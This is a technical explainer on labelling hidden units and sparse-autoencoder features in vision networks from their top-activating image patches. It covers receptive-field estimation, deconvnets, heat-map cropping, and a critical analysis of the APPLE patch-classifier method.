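# Naming hidden units in vision networks by labelling their top image patches

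## What it means to give a hidden unit a name

A vision network is a program that computes an answer from the pixels of an image, such as the name of the object in the picture. It works in layers of simple calculations, and training on many example images adjusts the numbers inside them. The layers between the image and the answer are called hidden layers, and their individual outputs are called hidden units. Nobody chooses in advance what a hidden unit should respond to, but after training, some units give high values for lamps, wheels or beaks. Researchers have developed automatic methods for naming units with words like these. These methods gather the image regions where a unit's value is highest and match them to a list of concepts.

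### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

Most of this work began with convolutional networks, for years the standard design for image recognition. Their basic element is the filter, a small grid of numbers known as weights. The network lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. A negative total usually becomes zero. The filter then moves along and the calculation repeats. For a filter with weights w and constant b, the value at position p is

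A(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(q, c) · x(p + q, c)),

where x is the input, q runs over the cells of the filter and c over the channels of the input, which at the first layer are red, green and blue. The grid of all these values is the activation map. A filter whose weights fit a vertical edge gives a map with high values along vertical edges and low ones on plain areas.

Each layer after the first applies its own filters to the activation maps of the layer before it. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In a classifier, the last layers combine the results into one score per category.

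A unit is one scalar output inside the network, but in a convolutional layer the term usually means one channel, which is a filter together with its activation map. Papers also call it a neuron or a filter. AlexNet, a 2012 network that much of the early research examined, has 96 units in its first convolutional layer, each with a map of 55 by 55 values, and 256 units in its fifth, each with a map of 13 by 13. The region of the image that can affect a single value in the map is the unit's receptive field, and it grows with depth. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a version of AlexNet in which the receptive field measures 19 pixels on a side after the first pooling step and 195 after the last, so a value in a late layer can depend on most of the image.

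To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a set of images, called probe images, through the network. The image regions that activate the unit most are called its top patches.

The unit need not belong to the network itself. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, cite as a leading explanation that networks represent more concepts than they have units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to pull those concepts apart. It takes the list of numbers x that a layer produces, converts it into a longer list z in which only a few entries differ from zero, and rebuilds the original from z:

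z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(x − b))), x̂ = W₂z + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b to make the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to x. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), z is anywhere from twice to more than 100 times as long as x. Each entry of z is a feature of the sparse autoencoder. A feature, like a filter, yields a number for every input, so the same naming methods apply to it. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), Bouanani, Berend and colleagues labelled both kinds of unit with one procedure.

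### Why people wanted names, and wanted them automatically

Zhou and colleagues trained a network only to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, without labels for the objects in them, yet many of its later units responded to particular objects. Naming such units gives a first account of what a network has learned, and can also reveal problems. In a model for detecting melanoma, Bouanani and colleagues labelled one feature "dense scalp hairs" and another "longitudinal nail streaks". A dermatologist would want to know whether a cancer diagnosis depended on the hair.

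A display of top patches helps, but a person still has to interpret it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to remove that work by matching units directly with labelled concepts. Doing it by hand takes a lot of effort. Zhou and colleagues had human workers name each unit from 60 top images. At that rate, naming all 1,376 units in AlexNet's five convolutional layers would mean looking at more than 82,000 images, and AlexNet is small by later standards. The sparse autoencoders of Ferrando and colleagues have 8,192 features each.

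Checking a name properly costs far more than proposing one, because someone must also look at images to which the unit does not respond. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a complete check of one label for one unit costs about $600 with three paid raters, or nearly $5 million for 8,192 features. They cut the cost about 150-fold by choosing which images to show and pooling the ratings better. This makes it affordable to check a sample of units by hand, but naming every unit in every new network by hand remains impractical.

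### The procedure in four steps

The automatic methods use different tools but follow the same outline. We can illustrate the whole outline with an invented example, one unit in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs of birds into species.

1. Choose the units. Some researchers take every unit in a layer. Others first look for the units that matter most to the network's answers, as Konam, Quah and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE*, did. The layer makes a difference, since early units tend to respond to colours and simple lines and later ones to parts and whole objects.

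2. Collect their top patches. The researcher runs 1,000 bird photographs through the network, records the unit's activation maps and cuts out the nine regions with the highest values. Seven show beaks. Two show twigs.

3. Match the patches to a vocabulary, meaning a list of labels fixed in advance. Here the list is *beak*, *wing*, *foot* and *none*. The matching can rely on a classifier trained for the purpose, on annotations that people have drawn on the images, or on a model that compares images with phrases. If it works correctly, seven patches come out as *beak* and two as *none*, and the majority gives the unit its name.

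4. Test the label, on images that played no part in choosing it.

Matching errors can make a label look better than it is. A classifier that mistakes twigs for beaks would label all nine patches as beaks, hiding the two that should cast doubt on the label. The vocabulary also limits the result. All nine patches show something thin and pointed, so "thin pointed shape" may describe the unit better than "beak", but the vocabulary doesn't include it.

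A fixed vocabulary makes labels easy to count and compare across units, but a unit whose concept is missing from the list gets a poor label or none. Free-form methods let a language model write the description. In *LINE*, for instance, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have the model propose concepts, generate images of them and revise the proposals according to how strongly the unit responds. However, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), who worked partly with bird photographs, report in *From Activation to Intervention* that people find many sparse-autoencoder features hard to put into words at all.

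### What the label "beak" can claim

Once the unit has its name, a reader may take the word in any of these senses:

- The unit's top patches show beaks.
- The unit fires on beaks in general and on little else, where firing means that its activation exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The network uses the unit to recognise birds.

A unit can satisfy one of these and fail the others, and each calls for its own evidence.

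Looking at the top patches is enough to check whether the name fits them. Seven of nine show a beak, so the unit's top-patch precision, the share of top patches that show the named concept, is 78%. This is just above the 75% threshold that Zhou and colleagues used when they sorted units by type of concept. With only nine patches, precision would fall to 67% if one more showed a twig instead of a beak. Even nine beaks out of nine would not show which part of the patch activates the unit. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit for cartons that could be mislabelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons.

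Whether the unit fires on beaks in general depends on its response to all images, including the many that rank far below the top nine. Suppose the researcher tests it on 1,000 new photographs, 500 of which show a beak. The unit fires on 200 photographs, and 150 of those show a beak. It therefore fires on 30% of the beak images (its hit rate), and 25% of its firings are on images without a beak (its false share). The researcher could not have learned from the top patches that the unit misses 70% of beak images.

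*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why a test needs both figures. Given six images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, a unit fires only on the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet". The label "animal" also fits every image on which the unit fires, and only the hit rate shows that it is too broad, because the unit fires on just three of the six animals. The label "dog" is too narrow. The unit fires on every dog, but one of its three firings is on the cat.

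Real units often do badly on this test. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on AlexNet and found that even its most selective units missed many images of their category, fired on many images outside it, or both. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report a result that sounds more favourable. They found a unit that responds to airplanes in a network trained on scenes. With a single threshold, it separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. The two findings are compatible because airplanes are rare, filling only two of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the photograph collection used for the test. Suppose the unit errs equally often on both groups and is shown 10,000 images spread evenly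 over the categories. It would fire on about 17 of the 20 airplanes and on more than 1,400 other things. A higher threshold would remove many of those false firings, but the unit would also miss more airplanes.

The choice of test images can also hide the fact that a name is wrong. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of an experiment with apples that are red when ripe and green when unripe. In that experiment, a brain response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. Likewise, if every photograph with a visible beak also has a visible eye, and the rest have neither, we cannot distinguish a beak unit from an eye unit by counting how often it fires. To separate the two, the test set has to include some images with only a beak or only an eye.

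Pohl and colleagues treat the downstream effects of a unit's response as a separate matter, and counting how often a unit fires can't show that the network uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the unit and watch the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this by forcing units to zero. In their scene network, removing four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer cut the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is good evidence that the network relies on units with sensible names, but it doesn't show that every well-named unit matters, because the researchers picked these four for their effect on accuracy and looked at the names afterwards.

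In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that reconstructs radar images affected by a grainy noise called speckle. They chose units by what they respond to, and found 36 that respond selectively to speckle. Resetting those units to the values they take on a clean image made the reconstruction slightly worse, while doing the same to 64 other units, chosen for their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44.1% of the lost quality. The model is a transformer and speckle is a kind of noise, so the result does not carry over directly to body parts in a bird classifier, but it does show that a strong, selective response is not proof that a model uses the unit.

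The matching experiment for the invented unit is to set it to zero and see how many species the network then gets wrong. If accuracy did not change, "beak" could still be a correct description of what the unit responds to, since several units often respond to the same concept and the others may make up for the loss. A fall in accuracy would show that the network depends on the unit, but perhaps for detecting twigs, which could help with species that people mostly photograph on branches. The researcher could check by comparing the fall on photographs with a beak but no twigs to the fall on photographs with twigs but no beak.

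## Finding the image patches that excite a unit

Before anyone can name a unit, the method has to convert the highest values in its activation map into image patches. There are several ways to draw a patch's boundary, and the choice affects which names seem to fit. In the bird example, a loose boundary would include the whole head, while a tight one would include only the tip of the beak.

### Cutting out the receptive field

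The simplest option is to cut out the full receptive field, which depends only on the design of the network. For a network whose layers form a single chain, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁,

where kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, and the pooling blocks after them are 3 values wide. The receptive field after that pooling step is therefore 1 + 10 + 2 · 4 = 19 pixels wide.

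The 195-pixel field after the last pooling step covers three quarters of the area of an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for these networks. For units near the border, part of the field falls outside the image. Later networks have larger fields, such as 483 pixels for ResNet-50 (2015) and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2 (2016). For a late unit in such a network, cropping the image to the receptive field returns the whole image.

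Most of that area has little influence on the unit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that a central pixel can reach the unit by many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the edge has only a few. For example, with a single row of pixels and four layers of filters two wide, all weights equal to one, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the unit. With more layers, this pattern approaches a bell curve. For n layers of equal-weight filters of width k, the curve's standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). The standard deviation therefore grows with the square root of the depth, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the depth. Twenty layers of such filters, each three wide, give a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence comes from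 the central 15 pixels.

Training widens the effective region without filling the theoretical field. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to segment street scenes, the effective region grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, while the theoretical field was 505 pixels across.

### Covering parts of the image

Zhou and colleagues estimated by experiment which region of an image matters to a unit. They ran about 200,000 images through the network, roughly half showing objects and half scenes, and took the images that activated the unit most. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11-by-11-pixel square of random pixels covering a different spot, with the spots 3 pixels apart. A large change in activation meant that the covered content mattered to the unit. They mapped these changes for each image, centred each map on the position where the unit was most active,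 and averaged the maps.

The table gives the side length of the receptive field, in pixels, for the network trained on scenes and for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's object photographs.

| Layer | Full field | Estimated, scene network | Estimated, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
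| Fourth convolutional | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the last row, the estimated region covers about an eighth of the full field's area. The method works without knowledge of the network's internals, but it is slow because 60 images with 5,000 copies each take 300,000 runs. It also gives one average region per unit, so the region stays the same size even when a beak is larger in one photograph than in another.

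### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

An earlier method, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), tries to show which structures inside the region caused the response. It attaches a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to the network under study. The deconvnet uses the same filters and pooling blocks in reverse order and needs no further training.

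1. Silence the other activations. The researcher runs an image forward, recording which position in each pooling block held the largest value. These records are the switches. The researcher then sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one.

2. Unpool. If a block held the values 1, 7, 3 and 2, pooling kept the 7 and the switch recorded the second position. On the way back, the signal goes to the second position and the other three receive zero.

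3. Rectify. Negative values become zero, because the activations in the forward network are never negative.

4. Filter. The deconvnet applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the positions below that fed into it, in proportion to the weights.

The last three steps repeat, layer by layer, until the signal reaches the pixels. The result looks like a small piece of the original image, with some structures stronger than others. Zeiler and Fergus showed these projections for the nine strongest activations of each unit they displayed, beside the corresponding image patches. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all emphasised the grass in the background. Someone naming the unit from the patches alone would probably have focused on the foreground objects.

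They also checked some projections by sliding a grey square over the image. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the unit's activity fell sharply. This is good evidence that the projection marks the right place, but weaker evidence about which detail there matters, since the square covers them all at once.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found that the details in a projection depend little on which unit it starts from. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the switches and changed only the starting unit. A randomly chosen unit gave nearly the same picture as the most active one, and so did a random mixture of all the units, especially in deep layers. The switches come from the photograph, so the projection mostly reproduces the photograph's edges. It looks confined to one spot only because a unit cannot depend on anything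 outside its receptive field. The deconvnet is therefore a reasonable guide to where to crop, but checking that the grass unit responds to grass would need a separate test, such as covering only the grass.

The gradient is a close relative of the deconvnet. It measures how much the unit's value would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the computer obtains it by a similar pass down through the layers. The main difference lies in the rectifying step. If R is the signal coming from the layer above and x is the value that entered this step on the forward run, the signal passed down is

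- max(0, R) in the deconvnet;
- R where x is positive and 0 elsewhere, for the gradient.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) gives a practical reason to prefer this kind of backward pass. In a network without pooling layers, and therefore without switches, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for higher layers. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the gradient pictures also changed little when they chose a different unit.

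### Cropping from a heat map

A method that takes less computation is to enlarge the activation map to the size of the image, keep the area above a threshold and crop around it. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) did this with a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's maps, using a different set of weights for each category. They kept everything above 20% of the highest value and drew a box around the largest connected area. On photographs of 200 bird species, 41.0% of the boxes matched the bird, compared with 5.5% by chance. A box counted as a match if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

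The same calculation works for one unit's map, but the result depends on the threshold. Suppose the beak unit reaches 10 on a beak and 3 on the eye beside it. A threshold of 20% of the maximum keeps both, while 50% keeps only the beak. *Network Dissection* instead sets each unit's threshold so that a fixed fraction of its values over all images exceed it. The crop is also coarse, because each cell of a 13 by 13 map covers about 17 by 17 pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

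Gradients can also help place the crop. *Grad-CAM* (2016) makes a heat map by combining a convolutional layer's activation maps, using gradients to weight each one. It was designed to explain a network's output, but it can also be applied to a hidden unit's value, using the maps of an earlier layer. The heat map is coarse, so the method can multiply it by a finer gradient image to restore detail. Where people have annotated body parts, researchers can also train a regression to adjust the box for each unit.

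Cropping at the peak of an activation map assumes that the cause of the response is close to the peak. That assumption is less safe in a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and lets all of them exchange information in every layer. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features from the transformer in CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A feature they called "despair" was most active on a piece of floor, but tracing the activation back to the input led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

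To test the tracing, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches from the original image one by one. The feature's activation recovered faster when they added patches in order of traced influence than in order of activation. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the peak and its cause were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. Judging a mismatch is partly subjective, but cropping at the peak seems to work for most features, even in layer 22, where it gives a misleading patch for perhaps one in seven.

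### What people saw in the patches

Zhou and colleagues used their estimated receptive fields to cut each unit's 60 strongest images down to the region that responded. They then showed these segmented images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker wrote down the theme that the 60 images shared, in any words, and marked the images that did not fit it. The worker then assigned the theme to one of six groups, from low-level to high-level:

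- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or leg
- objects, such as a car or person
- scenes, such as a kitchen

To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images that clearly did not belong, and workers could submit only after marking them as exceptions.

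In the comparison of layers, a unit counted as a detector of its theme only if its top-patch precision was above 75%, meaning that at least 46 of its 60 images fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold. Early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The object network had more units for object parts than the scene network, especially around the fourth convolutional layer, while the scene network had more for whole objects and scenes.

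In the scene network's last pooling layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people, and six each to a different type of lamp. The number of units per object correlated with how common the object was in a set of annotated scenes (0.54) and with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a scene (0.84). The names therefore partly reflect the task and not only the workers' imagination.

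The precision figures are probably too high, because the same person chose the theme and decided which images fitted it, and more images fit a broad theme than a narrow one. The answers were also hard to count because workers used their own words. To compare units with objects in the annotated scenes, the researchers had to match those words to a fixed list by hand.

### Choosing which patches to collect

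The number of patches affects how much we can trust the precision. If we treat the patches as a random sample of a unit's strong responses, a precision of 75% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with nine patches and 6 with 60. A larger sample also includes lower-ranked patches, which may fit the theme less well.

Taking several patches from one image can make a unit look more consistent than it is. One photograph of a flock might supply all nine top patches for the beak unit. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, keep only one patch per image. They divide the image into a grid, run each square through the network separately and keep the square with the largest total activation. The network receives nothing else, so the response must come from that square. However, the grid can cut a beak in half, and the unit's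 response may depend on surroundings that the square leaves out.

They repeat this over many images because one image gives only local information about a unit. Konam and colleagues instead work from one image at a time, using a deconvnet to find patches for five units in each of three layers. This suits their aim of explaining a single classification, but it cannot show that a unit responds to beaks in general, because finding a common theme requires several patches.

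Ranking images also requires a single score for each activation map. Suppose one photograph gives a value of 10 at one position of a 13 by 13 map and zero elsewhere, and another gives 2 everywhere. The first has the higher maximum, but its average is 0.06, compared with 2 for the second. Ranking by maximum therefore favours small, distinct things such as beaks, while ranking by average favours patterns that fill the picture, such as gravel.

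A unit can't be named after something that is missing from the probe images. Zhou and colleagues ranked their mixed set by the average activation of a whole layer, and the top images for the second pooling layer were similar in both networks. In the last hidden layer, 78 of the object network's top 100 images came from ImageNet, compared with 24 for the scene network. Probing the object network with scenes alone would have left out most of its top images. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) probed a CLIP network with a million images from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned pictures. Top images still need to be cropped when the probe set is larger. FALCON, a method that *CoSy* (2024) describes, matches cropped top images with captions from LAION-400M.

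Adding images with low activation also helps. Gu and colleagues gave a language model evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar images activated it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For one network tested on bird photographs, top images with the active regions marked gave 66.3%, while a written description based on top images gave 62.8%. Adding low-activation images to the top ones raised accuracy to 73.0%. Also including pictures reconstructed after weakening and strengthening the feature raised it to 74.8%, but slightly lowered accuracy for the same network on ImageNet.

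### Why patch size limits the choice of layer

Konam and colleagues looked for eyes, ears, noses, fur and paws in photographs of polar bears, but only in layers 5 to 7 of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. They found that patches from the first few layers were too small for training a classifier, and that patches from the last few contained too many different parts for a single label. If we count only convolutional layers, the receptive field formula gives a width of 3 pixels in the first layer, 24 to 40 in layers 5 to 7 and 196 in the last. A patch 3 pixels wide can show an edge or a colour but not an ear. One that is 196 pixels wide covers 77% of a 224 by 224 pixel image and may well contain the bear's whole face.

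The content of the patches changes along with their size. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects.

A tighter crop would solve part of the problem in late layers. The 72-pixel region that Zhou and colleagues estimated for AlexNet's last pooling layer covers a tenth of a 224-pixel image, compared with three quarters for the full receptive field. But a tighter crop would not help with a unit that responds to whole dogs, because any patch that shows the dog also shows its eyes, ears and nose.

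## Training a classifier to label the patches

In layers 5 to 7 of VGG-16, a patch is often small enough to show a single body part, but someone still has to look at it and write down "nose" or "paw". Konam and colleagues trained a second model to do this. Their method, APPLE (short for Automatic Patch Pattern Labeling for Explanation), explains how a network classified one photograph:

1. Run the photograph through the network and note the category, such as polar bear. APPLE goes on only if it has a patch classifier for that category.

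2. Score the units in layers 5, 6 and 7 by importance and keep the top five in each layer.

3. Trace each of the 15 units back to a patch of the photograph with a deconvnet.

4. Label every patch with the patch classifier, a separate model that chooses from a short vocabulary, and sort the patches by its confidence.

### Four measures of importance

Konam and colleagues looked for units that pass a strong signal on to later layers. They score a unit by its activations or by the weights that the next layer applies to them. Let A(c, j, k) be the activation of channel c at row j and column k, and let W(a, b) be the weights that connect it to a unit in the next layer. The offsets a and b run over a small window, which is 3 by 3 in VGG-16. The four measures are

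- activation sum: Σ A(c, j + a, k + b)
- activation variance: Var A(c, j + a, k + b)
- weight sum: g · Σ W(a, b)
- weight variance: g · Var W(a, b)

where g is 1 if A(c, j, k) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

The sum and the variance can rank units differently, because the sum favours even areas and the variance sharp spots. Nine activations of 2 have a sum of 18 and a variance of 0, while a single 9 among eight zeros has a sum of 9 and a variance of 8. Summing weights has a further weakness, because positive and negative weights cancel. A filter with four weights of +1, four of −1 and a zero has a weight sum of zero, although it can greatly change the next layer's values.

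The factor g is probably meant to drop units that are inactive on the photograph, but as printed it drops nothing, because no activation in VGG-16 is below zero. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes how the network replaces negative values with zero after every layer. The condition A > 0 would work. Without it, the weight measures give the same ranking for every photograph, since the weights stay fixed after training.

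It is also unclear whether a unit is a single position in an activation map or the whole map. The formulas score a single position, but *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam and colleagues, 2017) restates the activation measures as sums and variances over a unit's whole map. If a unit is a whole map, each of the three layers has 256 units, and APPLE keeps about 2% of them.

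None of the four measures uses the network's output. A unit that responds strongly to snow gets a high activation sum even if the score for "polar bear" would be the same without that unit. Lengerich and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that includes the output. They make 50 copies of the photograph, multiply each pixel by a random number close to 1, and calculate the correlation between the unit's activation and the network's output across the copies. A high correlation is still weaker evidence than a change in output when the unit is switched off, because another unit that varies in the same way could have caused the correlated changes in output.

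### Building the patch classifier

The vocabulary for polar bears and Great Pyrenees, a breed of large white dog, was *eyes*, *ears*, *nose*, *fur* and *paws*. The vocabulary for people was *head*, *torso*, *hand*, *leg* and *foot*. Each vocabulary also had the label *none*, for background and for parts of the object that are hard to tell apart. The training patches for *none* came from the backgrounds of the same photographs.

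Konam and colleagues cropped about 80 patches by hand for each label, or 480 for each kind of object. Each patch was 128 by 128 pixels. The animal patches came from ImageNet and the person patches from INRIA, a collection of photographs for training person detectors.

The classifier is a support vector machine, or SVM, combined with a method called AdaBoost. An SVM separates two groups of examples. It compares a new patch x with training patches xᵢ and calculates

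f(x) = b + Σᵢ uᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where yᵢ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and training sets the numbers uᵢ and b. The sign of f(x) decides the group. The exponential is close to 1 when two patches are nearly identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more, at a rate set by γ. Choosing among six labels takes several of these two-way decisions.

AdaBoost trains a series of classifiers and lets them vote. After each round it gives more weight to the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. In the standard version, a classifier that errs on a weighted share ε of the examples gets a vote of

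v = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).

If ε is 20%, the vote is 0.69. The weights of the misclassified examples double and the others halve, so the misclassified fifth then carries as much weight as all the rest. *Face Detection Using Adaboosted SVM-Based Component Classifier* (2008) explains that an SVM is too strong to benefit from this reweighting unless the researcher first weakens it. The paper does so with a low γ, which smooths the boundary between the groups.

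Konam and colleagues trained on 80% of the patches and tested on the other 20%. The classifier labelled 80% of the test patches correctly, compared with 17% for guessing among six labels. However, a fifth of 480 patches is only 96, or 16 per label. A standard bound in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows how much uncertainty this leaves. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate L satisfies

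L ≤ L̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where L̂ is the error rate on n test examples. For 96 patches and δ = 0.05, the last term is 12.5 percentage points. The accuracy on new hand-cropped patches could therefore be as low as 67.5%. The bound also assumes that the test patches played no part in choosing the classifier. Konam and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on one part of the data and testing on the rest. If they included the 96 test patches in that step, the margin should be wider.

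### Results on 360 photographs

The researchers then searched the internet for 120 photographs of each kind of object, with varied poses, lighting and surroundings. Taking 15 patches from each photograph gave 5,400 patches for each importance measure. The researchers judged by hand whether each patch contained any part of the object and whether its label was correct. For comparison, they also picked five units at random in each of the three layers.

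| How the units were chosen | Patches on the object | Top label correct | Correct label in top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sum | 91% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
| Weight variance | 92% | 63.2% | 78.4% |
| Activation sum | 93% | 69.7% | 83.2% |
| Activation variance | 91% | 64.1% | 87.1% |
| At random | 54% | 61.4% | 78.2% |

Patches chosen by each of the four measures fell on the object far more often than randomly chosen patches did. The standard is lenient, since a patch of snow with a few pixels of fur at its edge counts as a success. Konam and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that the patches contribute strongly to the classification, but a patch can lie on the bear without affecting the network's answer.

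The random comparison may also mix two effects. If a unit is a single position in an activation map, choosing units at random also chooses places in the photograph at random, and many of those places are background. Some of the gap would then come from looking where activations are high, whichever unit they belong to. A better control would choose random channels and crop the photograph where each one peaks.

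Lengerich and colleagues found that patches on the object can still be uninformative. They worked with a network that separates photographs with people from photographs without them, and trained a small second network on the patches that each measure selected. Patches chosen by weight sum lay on the person 94% of the time, but the small network reached only 60.7% accuracy with them. Another measure, which favours units whose activation stays steady across the 50 altered copies, chose patches that lay on the person 96% of the time, and the small network reached 94% accuracy with those. The location figures come from only 35 patches in each of five photographs, so the difference in location amounts to three or four patches, while the accuracies differ by about 33 percentage points.

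### What the label score measures

The label results look quite different from the location results. The top label was correct for 61.0% to 69.7% of patches from important units, compared with 61.4% of patches from random units. It was correct slightly less often for units chosen by weight sum than for random units.

Konam and colleagues consider this unsurprising because *none* is one of the labels. When a random unit leads to a patch of snow, the classifier is right if it answers *none*. If it labels 62% of body-part patches and 62% of background patches correctly, it scores 62% on any mixture of the two. In an extreme case, all 15 units might respond to snow, and the classifier might answer *none* each time. The label score would be 100% even though no unit responded to the bear.

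The score therefore measures patch-classifier accuracy, which is how often the second model gives a patch the label that a person would give it. The paper calls this label precision, which is easy to confuse with top-patch precision. The score provides little information about the units, which affect it only through the patches they supply.

Activation sum scored 8.3 percentage points higher than random choice. This difference is probably not due to chance alone, since its standard error is only about 3.5 points even if we count each photograph as a single observation. But it could arise simply because regions with high activation are sharper or have more contrast, which would make them easier to label.

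The paper describes the labels as much more accurate than random guessing, which is true, but random guessing is a weak baseline. Of the patches from random units, 46% contained no part of the object. If the correct label for all of these is *none*, a program that always output *none* would score at least 46% on that set, at most about 15 points below the classifier's 61.4%.

The correct label was among the classifier's top two for 78.4% to 87.1% of the patches from important units, compared with 78.2% for random ones. The classifier often confused eyes with noses and fur with background. Confusing fur with background is especially a problem for polar bears, because it leaves unclear whether a unit responded to the animal or to the snow around it. A list of two labels would narrow the options, but a person would still have to look at the patch to choose between them.

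### From hand-cropped patches to the network's patches

The classifier's accuracy fell from 80% on hand-cropped patches to 61–70% on the patches APPLE selected. Konam and colleagues blame the choice of classifier, the small training set and the low resolution of the images. The two sets of patches also differ in ways that more training data of the same kind would not fix.

The training patches were larger than the units' patches, at 128 pixels wide against 24 to 40 for the receptive fields in layers 5 to 7. A patch 24 pixels wide has only 576 pixels, compared with 16,384 in a training patch, and enlarging it would not restore the missing detail. The framing also differs, because a person who crops an ear includes the whole ear, while a unit's patch may contain half an ear and some sky.

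The classifier's accuracy may depend just as much on how common each label is. In the training data, every label was about equally common. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of the patches showing eyes, ears, noses or paws, but for only 60% of those showing fur or background. On a balanced test it scores 80%. If fur and background make up 80% of the patches that the network supplies, its score drops to 66%, even though it recognises each label as well as before. Fur and background fill most of a typical photograph of a bear, so an effect like this is likely.

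Training the classifier on patches that the network selected and a person labelled would deal with all three differences. However, each new network would select different patches, so a person would have to label those too.

A vocabulary of body parts may also suit these layers poorly. Yu and colleagues examined which patches produce similar activations across a whole layer of VGG-16. In layer 8, just after the layers that APPLE uses, similar patches shared a texture or a simple shape, such as slanting lines, animal fur or water. Groups such as dog faces and insects appeared in layer 13. A unit in layer 6 that responds strongly to a bear's nose may well respond to any dark, round spot. This wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures, because the person checking the patches would also choose "nose" from the list.

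### Naming a unit by majority vote

APPLE works on one photograph at a time, so the same unit might get the label *nose* in one photograph and *paw* in the next, and the method has no step that combines these labels into a single name. A researcher could choose a single name by running the patch classifier on the unit's top patches from many photographs and taking the most common label, as in the beak example.

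As an illustration, take a unit whose 15 top patches all show noses. Suppose the classifier labels each patch correctly with probability 0.7, about the best figure for APPLE, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least eight of the 15 labels are correct is

Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.95,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of 15. The vote gives the right name about 95% of the time, although any single label is wrong 30% of the time. With nine patches the figure is 90%, and with five it is 84%. At an accuracy of 0.61, the low end of APPLE's results, 15 patches give 81%. These figures are slightly pessimistic, because with six labels to choose from, "nose" can win with fewer than eight votes if the errors are spread over the other five.

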